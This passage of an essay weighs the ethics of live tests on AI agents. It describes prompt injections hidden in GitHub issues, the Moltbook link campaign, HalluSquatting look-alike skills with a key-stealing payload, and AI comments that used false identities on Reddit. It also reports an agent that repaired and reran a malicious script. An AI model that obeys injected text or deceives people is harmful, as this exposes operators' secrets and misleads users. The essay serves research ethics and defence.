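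The study searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for such hidden text. Language models narrowed the results to 5,251 items, and the researchers read each one. They confirmed 2,281 hidden texts meant for AI agents. Two thirds of these came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks. The manual reading was essential, because the models had labeled 1,019 items as attacks and only 32 of them were. A separate search of the introductory pages of two million popular projects found four more attacks.

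The 43 attacks were few but well aimed:

- Nineteen tried to steal passwords or other secrets that the agent could reach, 16 tried to put the agent to work for the attacker, and eight tried to forge its decision about a report or a proposed change.
- Twenty-four addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read its configuration.
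- Nineteen targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

On November 10, 2026, 34 of the bug reports were still online with the hidden text intact. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the text. Closing a bug report leaves its text in place, so the text from a careless live test could keep reaching agents for months after the researcher has lost interest.

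To see whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five models with imitation tools, which recorded what the model tried to do without carrying it out. The smallest and fastest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight of the 43 attacks, or 19%. The other four complied with none. When they removed the hidden comments from the attacks, no model complied.

The zeros call for some caution. Each model answered each attack once, and no compliance in 43 independent tries is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The real uncertainty is larger because eleven of the attacks were copies of one text posted by a single account. The test also gave multi-step attacks only their first step in which to succeed. The models' instructions were typical of such agents but weren't copied from the targeted projects, whose own defenses might have changed the result in either direction.

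The study did not interact with anyone's agent, so it couldn't establish whether any attack had succeeded. It also counted only injections in hidden text. It couldn't always identify who was behind an attack. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, but criminals can use the same services. The study excluded 11 harmless injections that identified themselves as tests. It still counted any that called themselves tests but asked an agent to run commands, since an attacker can easily make the same claim.

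A project's maintainers face the same difficulty when they find an unannounced test, whereas with permission they would know whose it was.

### Rules of engagement

Before a permitted test starts, the tester and the host (the organization whose system is being tested) need to agree on terms, which security teams call the rules of engagement. These rules set the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the prohibited actions and the tester's legal protection. They also set when the host will fix what the tester finds and when the tester may publish.

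Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt this practice, with duties for both sides. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming, none of which reported the preparatory stage at which teams settle such rules.

| Stage | Host's duties | Tester's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Define the scope, the goals, the likely attackers and the evidence it wants | Contribute experience, and put the host's goals first |
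| Testing | Give reasonable legal protection to good-faith work | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
| Reporting | Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report faults under that policy |
| Repair | Settle who coordinates disclosure, and keep the tester informed | Coordinate disclosure if responsible for it, otherwise consider following up |

A host that accepts the terms in its column promises in advance to let the tester publish, which answers the common complaint that requiring permission lets a company hide bad results. A company that wants the test without that promise is asking for private consulting, from which the public learns nothing.

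Sinha and colleagues describe an opposing camp that considers AI different in kind from other software and wants separate disclosure centers and bug bounties for it. Against this view, they argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. The tool-call study supports their argument, since the central flaw it describes lies in ordinary programs that read text. Testers would need rules of engagement either way, because a separate AI institution would also have to tell them where to stop.

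Agents call for some extra terms, and *Agents of Chaos* suggests what they should be. The rules should list every channel the agent can use to reach outsiders and specify which to close. They should cap what the agent may spend and name a person who can cut off its access at any hour. The mailbox should contain invented messages, because the host can't consent on behalf of the people who wrote the real ones. Cleaning up afterward means checking the agent's memory, its scheduled jobs and any other agents it has contacted.

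### What permission leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that permitted tests show only what can happen in systems that someone chose to offer for testing. They may miss faults in systems whose owners refuse permission, how real operators set up their agents, and how many agents are exposed. Researchers can learn some of this without unauthorized attacks, but much more about some of these gaps than others.

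A refusal matters least when the researcher can get the software herself. She needs no permission to run an open-source agent on her own computer, and Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested the software of several projects this way. Refusal is a bigger problem when the agent runs only on its owner's servers, as a retailer's shopping assistant might. A researcher can open a customer account, but the assistant and its connections to other customers' orders still belong to the retailer. If the retailer says no, she can't build a faithful copy, and watching from outside will rarely reveal a fault that no one has exploited yet. The companies that refuse may also be the ones with the most to hide, in which case published results will make deployed agents look safer than they are.

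A project's public workflow files on GitHub often show what its agent may do and which tools it has, and at least some attackers read them. Researchers can use the same files to build a replica of a particular project's agent, which would be clearly better than using typical instructions, as Nakibly and Babo did. Tool servers also publish their request forms. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected forms from 106 public servers and found that 558 of 4,693 distinct forms could lead two programs to read the same request differently. About 60% of the servers had at least one such form. They measured this exposure in deployed systems by reading what the servers publish, but their count doesn't show how many of the differences an attacker could use.

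No comparable source exists for an assistant on somebody's laptop, because its permissions, memory and the warnings its owner has switched off are private. Volunteers could share their settings, but they would probably be the more careful operators.

The number of agents that would obey a stranger is the hardest figure to recover. The count of attacks on GitHub shows how often people try, and the replay shows which models might comply, but multiplying the two doesn't give the number of victims. Victims are also hard to count directly, because a stolen password usually leaves no public trace.

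Researchers could partly avoid this problem by using the hidden instructions for agents that some projects already put in their contribution forms. One project asks any automated agent to add three robot symbols to the title of its proposed change, and another asks the agent to name its tool and model. Nakibly and Babo checked one contribution to the second project and found that the agent had complied. A researcher could count such responses across thousands of public contributions without planting anything. But an agent that follows a project's form is arguably doing what its operator wants, so the count would be better evidence of how many agents read hidden text than of how many would betray their operators.

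Neither replicas nor observation can reliably show how many of the agents that ordinary people run in private share a fault. Researchers sought that kind of evidence directly by running live tests on Moltbook and on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons. Nobody needs the number if the vendor will fix the fault after seeing it work on a replica. The case for permission is weakest when the vendor replies that no real operator would set up an agent that way, because a demonstration on the researcher's own machine can't prove the vendor wrong.

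## The case for harmless tests on other people's agents

Researchers who test other people's agents without asking usually choose a benign payload to avoid harm. They seldom argue the ethics in full, but their reports rest on the claims that attackers already reach these agents, that getting consent from thousands of unknown operators is impractical, and that a harmless action proves the exposure while doing little damage.

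There is good evidence that attackers are trying to exploit agents. *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, describes a Moltbook account that posted about taking revenge on an abusive owner. Its other posts contained instructions for transferring cryptocurrency, and some agents replied to warn the others. Zenity Labs did not establish whether any agent had paid. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an account on ClawHub that published two malicious add-ons, called skills, in May 2026 for users of a stock-charting service.

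Both findings came from observation. *When Agents Talk* (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale, searching 228,684 Moltbook posts from more than 39,500 accounts for manipulation and other harmful content. But observation can't show what such text does on people's own machines, which supporters of live tests want to measure.

The claim about consent is only partly convincing. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million agents (Roytburg, 2026, in Fortune). A researcher can't easily ask 17,000 strangers for consent, but Moltbook could have written to many of them. Wiz also found 35,000 email addresses, presumably most of them operators', in an unprotected Moltbook database. According to the news site CTech, Wiz worked with Moltbook to secure the database before publishing. Moltbook therefore responded to security researchers and had a way to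 contact its users. A message announcing harmless tests over the next three months and explaining how to opt out would fall short of consent but would be much better than nothing.

### A thousand agents on a map

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the largest test of this kind. The team wanted to know how many Moltbook agents were really active and where they ran, and to show how easily an attacker could influence them. It planned to publish posts that would lead agents to open a link to its server, which would record each visitor's network address.

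Moltbook's standard instructions tell an agent to check in every 30 minutes and fetch the newest posts. At the time, cryptocurrency spam pushed new posts in the main forum out of view within minutes. The team's first post, written by hand, got five upvotes and a few visits. When the team reposted the text, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours because the site doesn't allow duplicates. A reworded version got no votes or comments.

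The team then moved to a private trial. It saved copies of the feed that Moltbook sends to agents, replaced one post with a draft, and served the edited copy to its own agents from a server it ran. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus. For each draft, the team noted whether the agents ignored it, voted or commented on it, or followed the link. The agents largely ignored simple injections and sometimes downvoted spammy posts. Posts that read like an interesting report from another agent worked much better.

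Back on Moltbook, the team opened several accounts because each could post at most once every 30 minutes. The team's software wrote a different text for each post to avoid further suspensions, and it had the accounts upvote the posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the team's own accounts, and 19 comments from other agents.

In under a week, agents at more than 1,000 network addresses opened the link. They made over 1,600 visits from more than 70 countries, and 468 of the addresses were in the United States. Zenity Labs plotted each address on a public world map. Other agents began publishing their own variations of the posts.

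#### What the live posts added

Tests on the copied feed had already shown that agents running popular models would follow the link. The live posts showed that strangers' agents would too, with whatever models and settings their operators had chosen. The posts also gave a rough minimum for the number of active agents, which no private trial could have provided.

The real site also differed from its published code. According to the code, new posts should gradually replace old ones at the top of the "Hot" feed, but some posts had stayed there for more than 17 days. A replica built from the code would have shown agents a different feed from the real one. This supports testing on the real service, although the team could find this discrepancy just by reading the site.

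The campaign is much weaker evidence about hijacking. In Zenity Labs' own trial, agents mostly ignored simple injections but followed links in posts that seemed interesting, which is part of their job. Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have put far more harmful instructions in the same posts, but nobody knows how many of the 1,000 agents would have sent a stranger their operator's passwords, and the number could be small. The team also didn't know how many agents had read the posts without following the link, so it couldn't calculate a success rate.

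Counting network addresses also gives only a rough count of agents. If someone runs 88 agents on one machine, they would usually count as one, while a single agent on a laptop that moves between home and office would count as two.

#### Whom Zenity Labs told

Zenity Labs' account mentions no notice to Moltbook or the operators before or after the campaign, no outside review of the plan, and no date for deleting the addresses. The Decoder's independent report, *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*, mentions none of these either.

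On its product page, Zenity defends the campaign as controlled, saying it stopped at measurement and "used only documented APIs and intended platform behaviors". The quoted claim is hard to accept, because Moltbook promoted a rule of one agent per person and suspended accounts for repetitive posting, and the team worked around both. The team responded to the suspension, the closest thing to a refusal it got from anyone, by varying its text.

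The campaign clearly affected outsiders, though probably not much. More than 1,000 strangers' machines made a request their operators hadn't asked for, and the operators paid for the computing. Zenity Labs reports no damage, though operators may not have noticed any.

The map might also reveal who owns some of the agents. Zenity Labs lists 14 countries that account for 828 addresses. The other 170 or more are spread over at least 56 countries, or about three per country. A point in the United States reveals little about anyone, but in a country with three such agents, people who know the local technology scene might guess who owns one.

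### Registering the names that models invent

When someone asks an agent to download a program by its short name, the model often has to supply the full address. If the program is newer than the model's training data, the model may invent one. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that the invented addresses are predictable enough for an attacker to register one before agents request it. They call this attack HalluSquatting, after typosquatting, which exploits human spelling mistakes in the same way.

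Most of the study affected no outsiders. The team asked six models, 100 times each, for the command to download ten recent projects from GitHub. The models gave the wrong address 92.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% for five older projects. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model invented an account name that anyone could have registered.

The team then asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to install each of 14 skills from ClawHub ten times. In 127 of the 140 trials, the agent chose an unregistered name that an attacker could claim. It chose the correct skill in the other 13. For one skill with 212,000 installations, agents on four different models chose the same unregistered name in 38 of 40 trials.

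#### The precautions

The researchers' institutional ethics board approved their plan before the experiments began. They registered the look-alike names on ClawHub and filled each listing with a copy of the original skill, so an outsider whose agent picked the wrong name would still get a skill that worked. They added malicious instructions only to copies on their own test machine, and the attack gave them control of it in 44 of 50 trials. They removed the look-alikes from ClawHub at the end and have not released the malicious version.

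On GitHub, the team registered the address that models most often invented for one popular project, software for using Apple's earbuds with other companies' devices. The paper's ethics section describes similar precautions. The public repository contained a copy of the real project, and the team made malicious changes only to files it had already downloaded. The team made the repository private between experiments and deleted it at the end.

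However, the team writes in another passage that it "briefly populated" the registered repository with its malicious content for the trials. One version of that content searched the whole disk for files of passwords and keys and sent them to the researchers' server. The two descriptions are compatible if the repository was private at the time, or if the team was loosely describing the local copies. The team also calls the repository benign in the paper's limitations section.

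If the passage is literally true, strangers were at risk, if only briefly. Across seven models in one coding assistant, about half of the answers gave the look-alike address. At that rate, if 20 strangers had asked their agents for the project while the malicious files were public, about ten would have received them. A log of when the repository was public and what it contained would be enough to determine whether strangers were at risk.

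#### What the registrations added

The researchers didn't need to register anything to find that 127 of the 140 names were free, but registration let them test ClawHub's own search. When they searched in English for three skills documented in Chinese, their look-alike ranked first, with a score more than twice that of the next result, and the genuine skill wasn't in the top ten. An agent that searched before installing could therefore still install the look-alike, which the naming trials alone had not shown.

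They might have been able to test this privately, because ClawHub's code is public. The security firm Silverfort notes this in *Hijacking trust*, a report on its own live test. A private copy of the marketplace would also need the catalog, and its search might not match the real one, as Moltbook's example shows, but testing on a copy would be a sensible first step.

The live step added less on GitHub, because an agent can clearly download from an address that exists. The repository's existence might matter for an agent that checks an address first, but the team could probably have kept strangers out by making the repository private and giving its own agents a login.

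Spira and colleagues don't say how many outsiders downloaded the look-alikes. Some probably did, because the team chose names that agents tend to ask for. Anyone who did received a working skill, but it won't get the original author's later fixes. Removing a listing from ClawHub doesn't remove copies already installed.

The harmless content also limited what the study could prove. The researchers acknowledge that it never tested the marketplace's malware checks. ClawHub replied that claiming a name isn't enough for an attack, because its scans block malicious releases. The researchers point to other studies in which malicious skills got past such scans. Their own live test showed that an attacker's skill could reach the top of the search results, but not that a harmful one would stay there.

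They had reported their findings to eleven companies and projects, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and ClawHub, and ten had replied by late May 2026. They still planned to inform others, such as the maker of the coding assistant Windsurf. The paper doesn't say whether ClawHub or GitHub knew about the look-alikes while they were online.

### When a payload is harmless

Two other tests on ClawHub show how much can depend on the design of the payload. In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and used a flaw in the site to raise its download count above 4,000. The Stack reports that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he cancelled the experiment. (The US research organization MITRE credits the skill with over 4,000 downloads within an hour in its summary of the test, MITRE (2026), but that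 is apparently the faked count.)

People who used O'Reilly's skill saw a message that they had been hacked harmlessly, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. A later version of the skill, listed on Playbooks' *What Would Elon Do?*, runs no commands. According to its text, the skill was a research demonstration, and the original version sent only an anonymous signal to count how often people ran it. O'Reilly also sent the developer fixes for the flaws he had found, and said he was working in public because he wanted the project to succeed.

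Silverfort ran a similar test and reported it to the OpenClaw security team in March. Its skill managed Outlook email and calendars. Silverfort used a flaw in the site to add more than 20,000 false downloads, and the skill then ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Each time, it sent the user's login name and the computer's domain name to Silverfort's server.

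Silverfort calls this payload low-impact and non-destructive, which is true of its effect on the machines. But the payload collected login names and company domains, which together are often enough to identify an employee. Silverfort could have counted users just as well by assigning each installation a random number. It needed the domains only to show that public companies were affected, and it could have recorded them without the login names. Its report doesn't mention notifying the people whose details it collected.

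It's also doubtful that the six days added much. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report, and Silverfort could have demonstrated the flaw by changing the count on a listing that nobody could install. The live run showed that people install what appears at the top of the rankings, but O'Reilly had given evidence of that two months earlier.

A payload also has to stay harmless after an agent has worked on it. In one trial by Spira and colleagues, an agent fixed a syntax error in a malicious script and reran the script until it had sent the data out. This happened during the researchers' own testing, but it means a tester can't make a dangerous script safe by breaking it, and has to leave the harmful step out of the payload entirely.

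### Safeguards

The argument for harmless tests depends on the harm being very small. That leads to six safeguards, most of which cost little.

A test's payload should trigger the least action that answers the question, and the tester's server should keep the least data. To count visitors by country, for example, the server can look up the country from each visitor's network address, use a secret key to convert the address into a code, and then discard the address. The code still reveals repeat visits. Once the tester deletes the key, nobody can feasibly recover the address from the code.

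The cap on how many agents a test reaches should depend on the test's purpose. Ten visits are enough to show that strangers' agents will follow a link. Estimating what share of agents would follow it takes about 96 randomly chosen agents to be accurate within ten percentage points, and about 1,070 to be accurate within three. The tester also has to know how many agents read the text, which Zenity Labs didn't.

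Zenity Labs also wanted to know how many agents were active, which a tester could estimate even under a cap. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Similarly, if a tester counted 100 agents one week and 100 the next, and ten appeared in both groups, the population would be roughly 100 × 100 / 10, or 1,000. This would involve 190 agents instead of 1,000, but the estimate would be imprecise, and probably too low, because the busiest agents are more likely to appear twice.

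Deleting the original posts would not have ended the Moltbook campaign, because other agents had published variations. If those kept the link, the team still had a stop switch, since it controlled the page visitors reached and could stop recording and show a plain notice instead. The team apparently kept counting visits. Zenity's product page gives totals of over 900 agents and 1,400 visits, lower than those in the main report, and refers readers to an "up to date" map.

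The tester should set a date in advance for deleting the data and keep to it. This matters more for Zenity Labs and Silverfort than for Spira and colleagues, who had little reason to collect anything from outsiders.

Removing a look-alike skill after a test can free its name for a real attacker, and the HalluSquatting paper includes a table of the names it used. A tester could transfer each name to the original skill's author or ask the platform to reserve it. ClawHub said it was considering reserving high-risk names.

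A tester can notify strangers afterward without knowing who they are, as O'Reilly did with an on-screen message. That message was itself the demonstration, so giving notice required no extra access to anyone's machine. If a payload can't display anything, the platform may be able to pass on a message.

| Safeguard | Zenity Labs on Moltbook | Spira and colleagues on ClawHub and GitHub |
|---|---|---|
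| Smallest payload | Harmless visit, but it recorded and mapped addresses | Harmless copies on ClawHub; conflicting descriptions for GitHub |
| Cap on reach | None described | None described, though the GitHub repository was private between experiments |
| Stop switch | Control of the linked page, but not of other agents' posts | Control of the listings, but not of installed copies |
| Data deletion | None described | None described, and probably little to delete |
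| Cleanup | None described | Look-alikes and repository removed; unclear who can now claim the skill names |
| Notice afterward | Public report only | Reports to vendors and platforms; no direct notice to outsiders described |

Spira and colleagues took more precautions than Zenity Labs, although their study needed strangers less. Their own agents produced all the results, and any outsider who downloaded a look-alike did so by accident. Zenity Labs could not have done its count without strangers, so a cap, a deletion date and notice were more important in its study.

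Part of the difference may arise because the university researchers went to an ethics board, while a security company usually has no such board. But approval doesn't guarantee every safeguard. The board approved the HalluSquatting plan, yet the published protocol has no limit on outside downloads and no way to notify people who received a look-alike.

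## What past disputes over live security research show about consent

Researchers tested strangers without their consent long before AI agents existed, and they usually gave the assurance that agent testers give now, that nothing harmful would happen. In the six cases below, the researchers meant no harm, and there is little evidence that they damaged any system. Most of the projects still led to a dispute, usually over the lack of consent.

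### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could hide a vulnerability in a patch that looked like a fix. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change recorded in a project's history).

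Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, describe a procedure designed to be safe. They used a program to find three places in the kernel where one more condition would create a vulnerability. For each, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that fixed a real minor bug but also added that condition. If a maintainer replied that the patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct one. They say no flawed patch got beyond email.

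The dangerous code never ran on anyone's machine, so the experiment had something like a benign payload, but nobody at Linux had agreed to it. The patches arrived in August 2020 under false identities, according to a timeline in a mailing-list exchange with Linux developer Kees Cook (2021). The researchers later explained in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they hadn't asked for consent because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the patches.

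The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper with ratings in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer had briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. After Lu announced the paper on Twitter, outside researchers wrote a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They objected that the study appeared to involve experiments on human subjects, the open-source developers. The conference chairs then asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research.

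In April 2021, the same group sent patches to Linux for another project, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, banned the whole university from contributing. The conference committee reopened the case. It said it had been a mistake to let the researchers consult the board after the experiment, and found that they had given the board too little detail (IEEE S&P, 2021).

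The committee never agreed on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but it had no doubt that the study violated their autonomy, which the Menlo Report protects even for people who aren't formal subjects. It also thought an experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm. The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

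### What three small patches cost

The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now forbid experiments that submit deliberately flawed patches, on the grounds that they put users at risk of software faults, drain developers' time and morale, and erode trust in the contributor and the contributor's organization.

Wu and Lu's precautions addressed the risk to users and apparently worked. IEEE S&P counted five patches from the two anonymous accounts. The developers accepted none of the three flawed patches. Of the other two, one was valid and entered the kernel, and one was unrelated to the study and came from one of the accounts by accident.

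The precautions did much less about the maintainers' time. Asked whether the project had wasted any of it, Wu and Lu answered "Unfortunately, yes", and said they had found no better solution than keeping the patches short. Most of the cost came later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had to recheck 435 commits associated with the university. It found 349 of them correct and 39 in need of fixing. (Most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered.)

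A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that the board thanked 85 developers for rechecking the university's patches. Another commenter blamed Kroah-Hartman for the extra work, saying he had acted alone and in anger instead of taking the incident to the board. That criticism is partly fair, since the three patches didn't themselves require anyone to recheck hundreds of others. But once maintainers knew that one group at the university had lied to them, they had no quick way to tell which of the university's other patches had been submitted in good faith. The recheck also had some value, because it found 39 faulty commits.

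The loss of trust also affected work that involved no deception. According to the open letter, maintainers were reverting and re-evaluating 190 patches unrelated to the experiment. In the mailing-list exchange, another developer, Pavel Machek, pointed out that there had been no deception in 2021, yet as late as April 29 that year an official notice still described commits from the university's addresses as made in bad faith. Cook agreed that the wording should have distinguished deliberate flaws from honest mistakes. In a statement on May 9, 2021, the university's computer science department largely confirmed the board's findings and apologized for the extra work.

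### Hijacked routers and borrowed browsers

The *Internet Census 2012* imposed on far more people, and much less is known about how it affected them. An anonymous researcher wanted to scan every address in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, and found that many routers and other devices accepted a blank or default password. The researcher put a scanning program on about 420,000 of these devices and published the results in 2013.

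The program ran at low priority and disappeared when a device restarted. It included a file with an explanation of the project and a contact address. No owner had consented, and no ethics board had reviewed the plan. The researcher reported no damage, but few home router owners would have noticed a slowdown or known the cause.

The hijacking soon looked unnecessary, because in August 2013 a University of Michigan team released ZMap, a program that could scan all of IPv4 for one type of service in under 45 minutes from a single machine. Researchers who scanned from their own computers still contacted strangers' devices without consent, but they didn't take any of them over.

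Encore, which Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster presented in 2015, measured censorship through the browsers of people who happened to visit websites whose owners had added a short piece of code. The code made each visitor's browser try to load a small file, such as an icon, from a site that a government might block, and then report whether it had succeeded. The researchers collected results from more than 88,000 network addresses in 170 countries.

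The site owners had agreed to the tests, but the visitors generally knew nothing about them. Loading an icon can't damage a computer, but the worry was that a government might see a visitor's machine requesting a forbidden site and assume the visitor had tried to view it. No such case is known, and the researchers reduced the risk by limiting the tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which ordinary web pages often contact.

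The researchers had consulted their universities' ethics boards, which did not object. The networking conference SIGCOMM published the paper but printed a statement above it saying that the conference endorsed neither the method nor the experiments. It also proposed that future guidelines require informed consent for any experiment that exposes users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm.

Encore shows that "harmless payload" can be too narrow a description. Its payload was harmless to the visitor's machine but could still have caused harm, depending on who was watching the network and which country the visitor was in.

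### Two ways to plant a package

Programmers download much of their code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In 2016, for his bachelor's thesis on typosquatting, University of Hamburg student Nikolai Tschacher uploaded about 200 packages whose names resembled those of popular ones. Anyone who mistyped a name got his package, which sent a report to his server and displayed a warning about the mistake. Over several months, his code ran more than 45,000 times on about 17,000 machines, often with administrator rights. Some belonged to government and military networks.

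In 2021 Alex Birsan, an independent researcher, described a similar method that he called dependency confusion. Many companies use private packages whose names sometimes leak into public code. Birsan registered those names on the public registries, and some companies' systems then fetched his version instead of their own. His code sent him the user name, machine name and file path. It reached more than 35 organizations, including Apple and Microsoft.

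Tschacher and Birsan both ran their own code on other people's machines and had it send back some data. If anything, Birsan's payload collected more sensitive details, because he needed to prove which company he had reached. The two cases differed mainly in consent. Birsan wrote that every organization he targeted had given permission for security testing, through a public bug bounty program or a private agreement. Tschacher couldn't have obtained such permission, because his design left to chance whose machines would run the code.

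The companies paid Birsan more than $130,000 in bounties, and Microsoft published advice on preventing the attack. Tschacher's thesis gave registries good evidence that the problem was real, but is hard to connect to any particular change in their rules.

The companies' permission didn't cover the registries that hosted Birsan's packages. Birsan had warned readers not to try the method without authorization, but within days of his article, other people uploaded hundreds of imitations, and registry staff had to deal with them. His case is still the best of the six on consent, but his agreements with the companies did nothing to address the extra work for the registries.

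### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were. In some comments, the AI adopted a false identity, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. For others, a model first used the recipient's earlier posts to estimate their age, gender and politics.

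The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written text. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. An ethics board had seen the plan and called it exceptionally challenging. It recommended telling participants as much as possible and following the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

The study put no computer at risk, but the moderators objected that it had manipulated people who had come to the forum to talk to other people, some about painful subjects. Reddit said it was considering legal action. The university at first defended publication, saying the risks were small, but it formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The board said it would review such studies more strictly and have researchers coordinate with online communities beforehand.

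### What a harmless payload covers

| Case | Who had agreed | Ethics board | Damage to systems | Time taken from unwilling people | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux patches | Nobody | Ruled it outside its remit, after the experiment | None known | Reviewers, then dozens of developers who rechecked old commits | University banned, honest patches under suspicion |
| *Internet Census 2012* | Nobody | None | None reported | Unknown | Most owners probably never found out |
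| Encore | Site owners, but not visitors | Did not object | None | Negligible | Conference declined to endorse the work |
| Typosquatting | Nobody | None known | None reported | Anyone who investigated the warning | Unclear |
| Dependency confusion | Targeted companies, but not registries | None | None reported | Registry staff | Little lost among the companies |
| Reddit comments | Nobody | Gave non-binding advice | None | Forum members and moderators | Moderators and Reddit condemned the study |

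The column on damage to systems is almost empty, partly because researchers designed their payloads carefully. But damage to other people's machines is also the harm researchers are least able to observe, so "none reported" in the Census and typosquatting cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

People lose time to a test even when its payload is benign. The maintainers had to read a flawed patch as carefully as a real one, and a harmless intrusion looks like a harmful one until somebody investigates it. A benign payload does even less to protect trust, because people who learn that a stranger deceived them will reasonably wonder what else the stranger has done. Encore also posed a different kind of risk, that a hostile government might harm a website visitor.

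Ethics boards were poor at identifying which projects would cause trouble. One board decided that the Linux study was outside its remit, and the Encore boards raised no objection. The Zurich board had doubts, but no one was required to act on them.

### The researchers' replies

Most of these researchers thought their findings justified the intrusion. Wu and Lu argued that users have a right to know about the risks in open-source software, and that exposing a weakness gets people to fix it. Their best example was a 2013 study Lu had worked on, which got a malicious app through Apple's review process. They said Apple soon strengthened its defenses as a result.

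The Linux experiment produced little new knowledge. Wu and Lu say the maintainers already knew that contributors could introduce bugs, deliberately or not. IEEE S&P found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and partly misleading, and noted that the developers may have had reasons other than the bugs for not accepting the three flawed patches. Even if the results had been clear, three failed attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. The more useful part of the project was probably its analysis of 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs. That analysis required no deception, and the kernel community's guidelines expressly allow such research on public records.

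The argument about realism is stronger. A maintainer who knows that fake patches are coming will read more carefully, and somebody who knows that a commenter is an AI may respond differently. One way to avoid this is to get agreement from the people in charge without warning each individual, as happens when employers send staff fake phishing emails. In their letter withdrawing the paper, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they should have sought approval from community leaders first.

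The kernel community's guidelines now require explicit agreement from each developer involved, after full disclosure, which rules out a surprise test even if the leaders approve. This will leave some questions about how maintainers behave under real conditions unanswered. The community evidently prefers that to being deceived, and it is entitled to, since its members would be doing the unpaid work. In the LWN discussion, one of the researchers who had complained to the conference allowed that research could go ahead without consent in very limited cases of overriding public interest, provided an independent committee oversaw it closely.

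For some projects, it is also practically impossible to ask everyone for permission. Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, interviewed 16 researchers who study the internet's infrastructure. One had scanned the whole internet and estimated that getting permission would have meant writing to the administrators of about 60,000 networks and waiting years for replies. The researchers interviewed make up for the lack of permission by testing in a laboratory first, limiting how fast they scan, and making their machines easy to identify and their teams easy to contact.

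These habits work tolerably well for scans because a single probe isn't disguised and burdens its recipient very little. The Linux patches and the Reddit comments were disguised and imposed a larger burden. Scale didn't excuse them either, because both communities had known leaders whom the researchers could have contacted.

Burnett and Feamster argued that asking Encore's visitors for consent could have made them less safe, because a visitor who had knowingly agreed to help measure censorship could not plausibly deny it to the police. This is a serious point, but it also counts against running the experiment at all in places where a web request could get somebody arrested.

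### What conferences now demand

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) examines how ethics rules developed at the four leading security conferences. Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned the hypocrite commits as a reason for the growing attention to ethics, though one senior researcher thought the case had only sped up a change already under way.

IEEE S&P responded to the Linux dispute by planning a standing ethics committee for 2022. The committee would examine any paper that authors or reviewers flagged, even if a university board had approved the research. The conference originally said the committee could reject papers, but under the current rules it can only recommend rejection to the program chairs.

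In its call for papers, IEEE S&P 2027 asks authors who experiment on live systems they don't own to discuss in detail what they did to limit harm or disruption. The possible harms listed include reading confidential information, overwriting data, interrupting service, wasting employees' time and "upsetting or confusing owners, operators, or users". This request is apparently new, because the ethics rules in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* cover disclosure and human subjects but have no such paragraph on live systems.

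Researchers running a live test on agents would meet only part of these rules by stating that the payload was harmless. If Spira and colleagues submitted their HalluSquatting study under them, they would also have to discuss the work their look-alike listings might have caused ClawHub's staff, and the confusion of anyone who found out they had installed one.

USENIX Security, another of the four, has tightened and then loosened its requirements for writing about ethics. It made an ethics section mandatory for 2025, and Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. For 2026 it required an analysis, on a separate page, of everyone with a stake in the research, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). The 2027 call strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no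 longer requires one.

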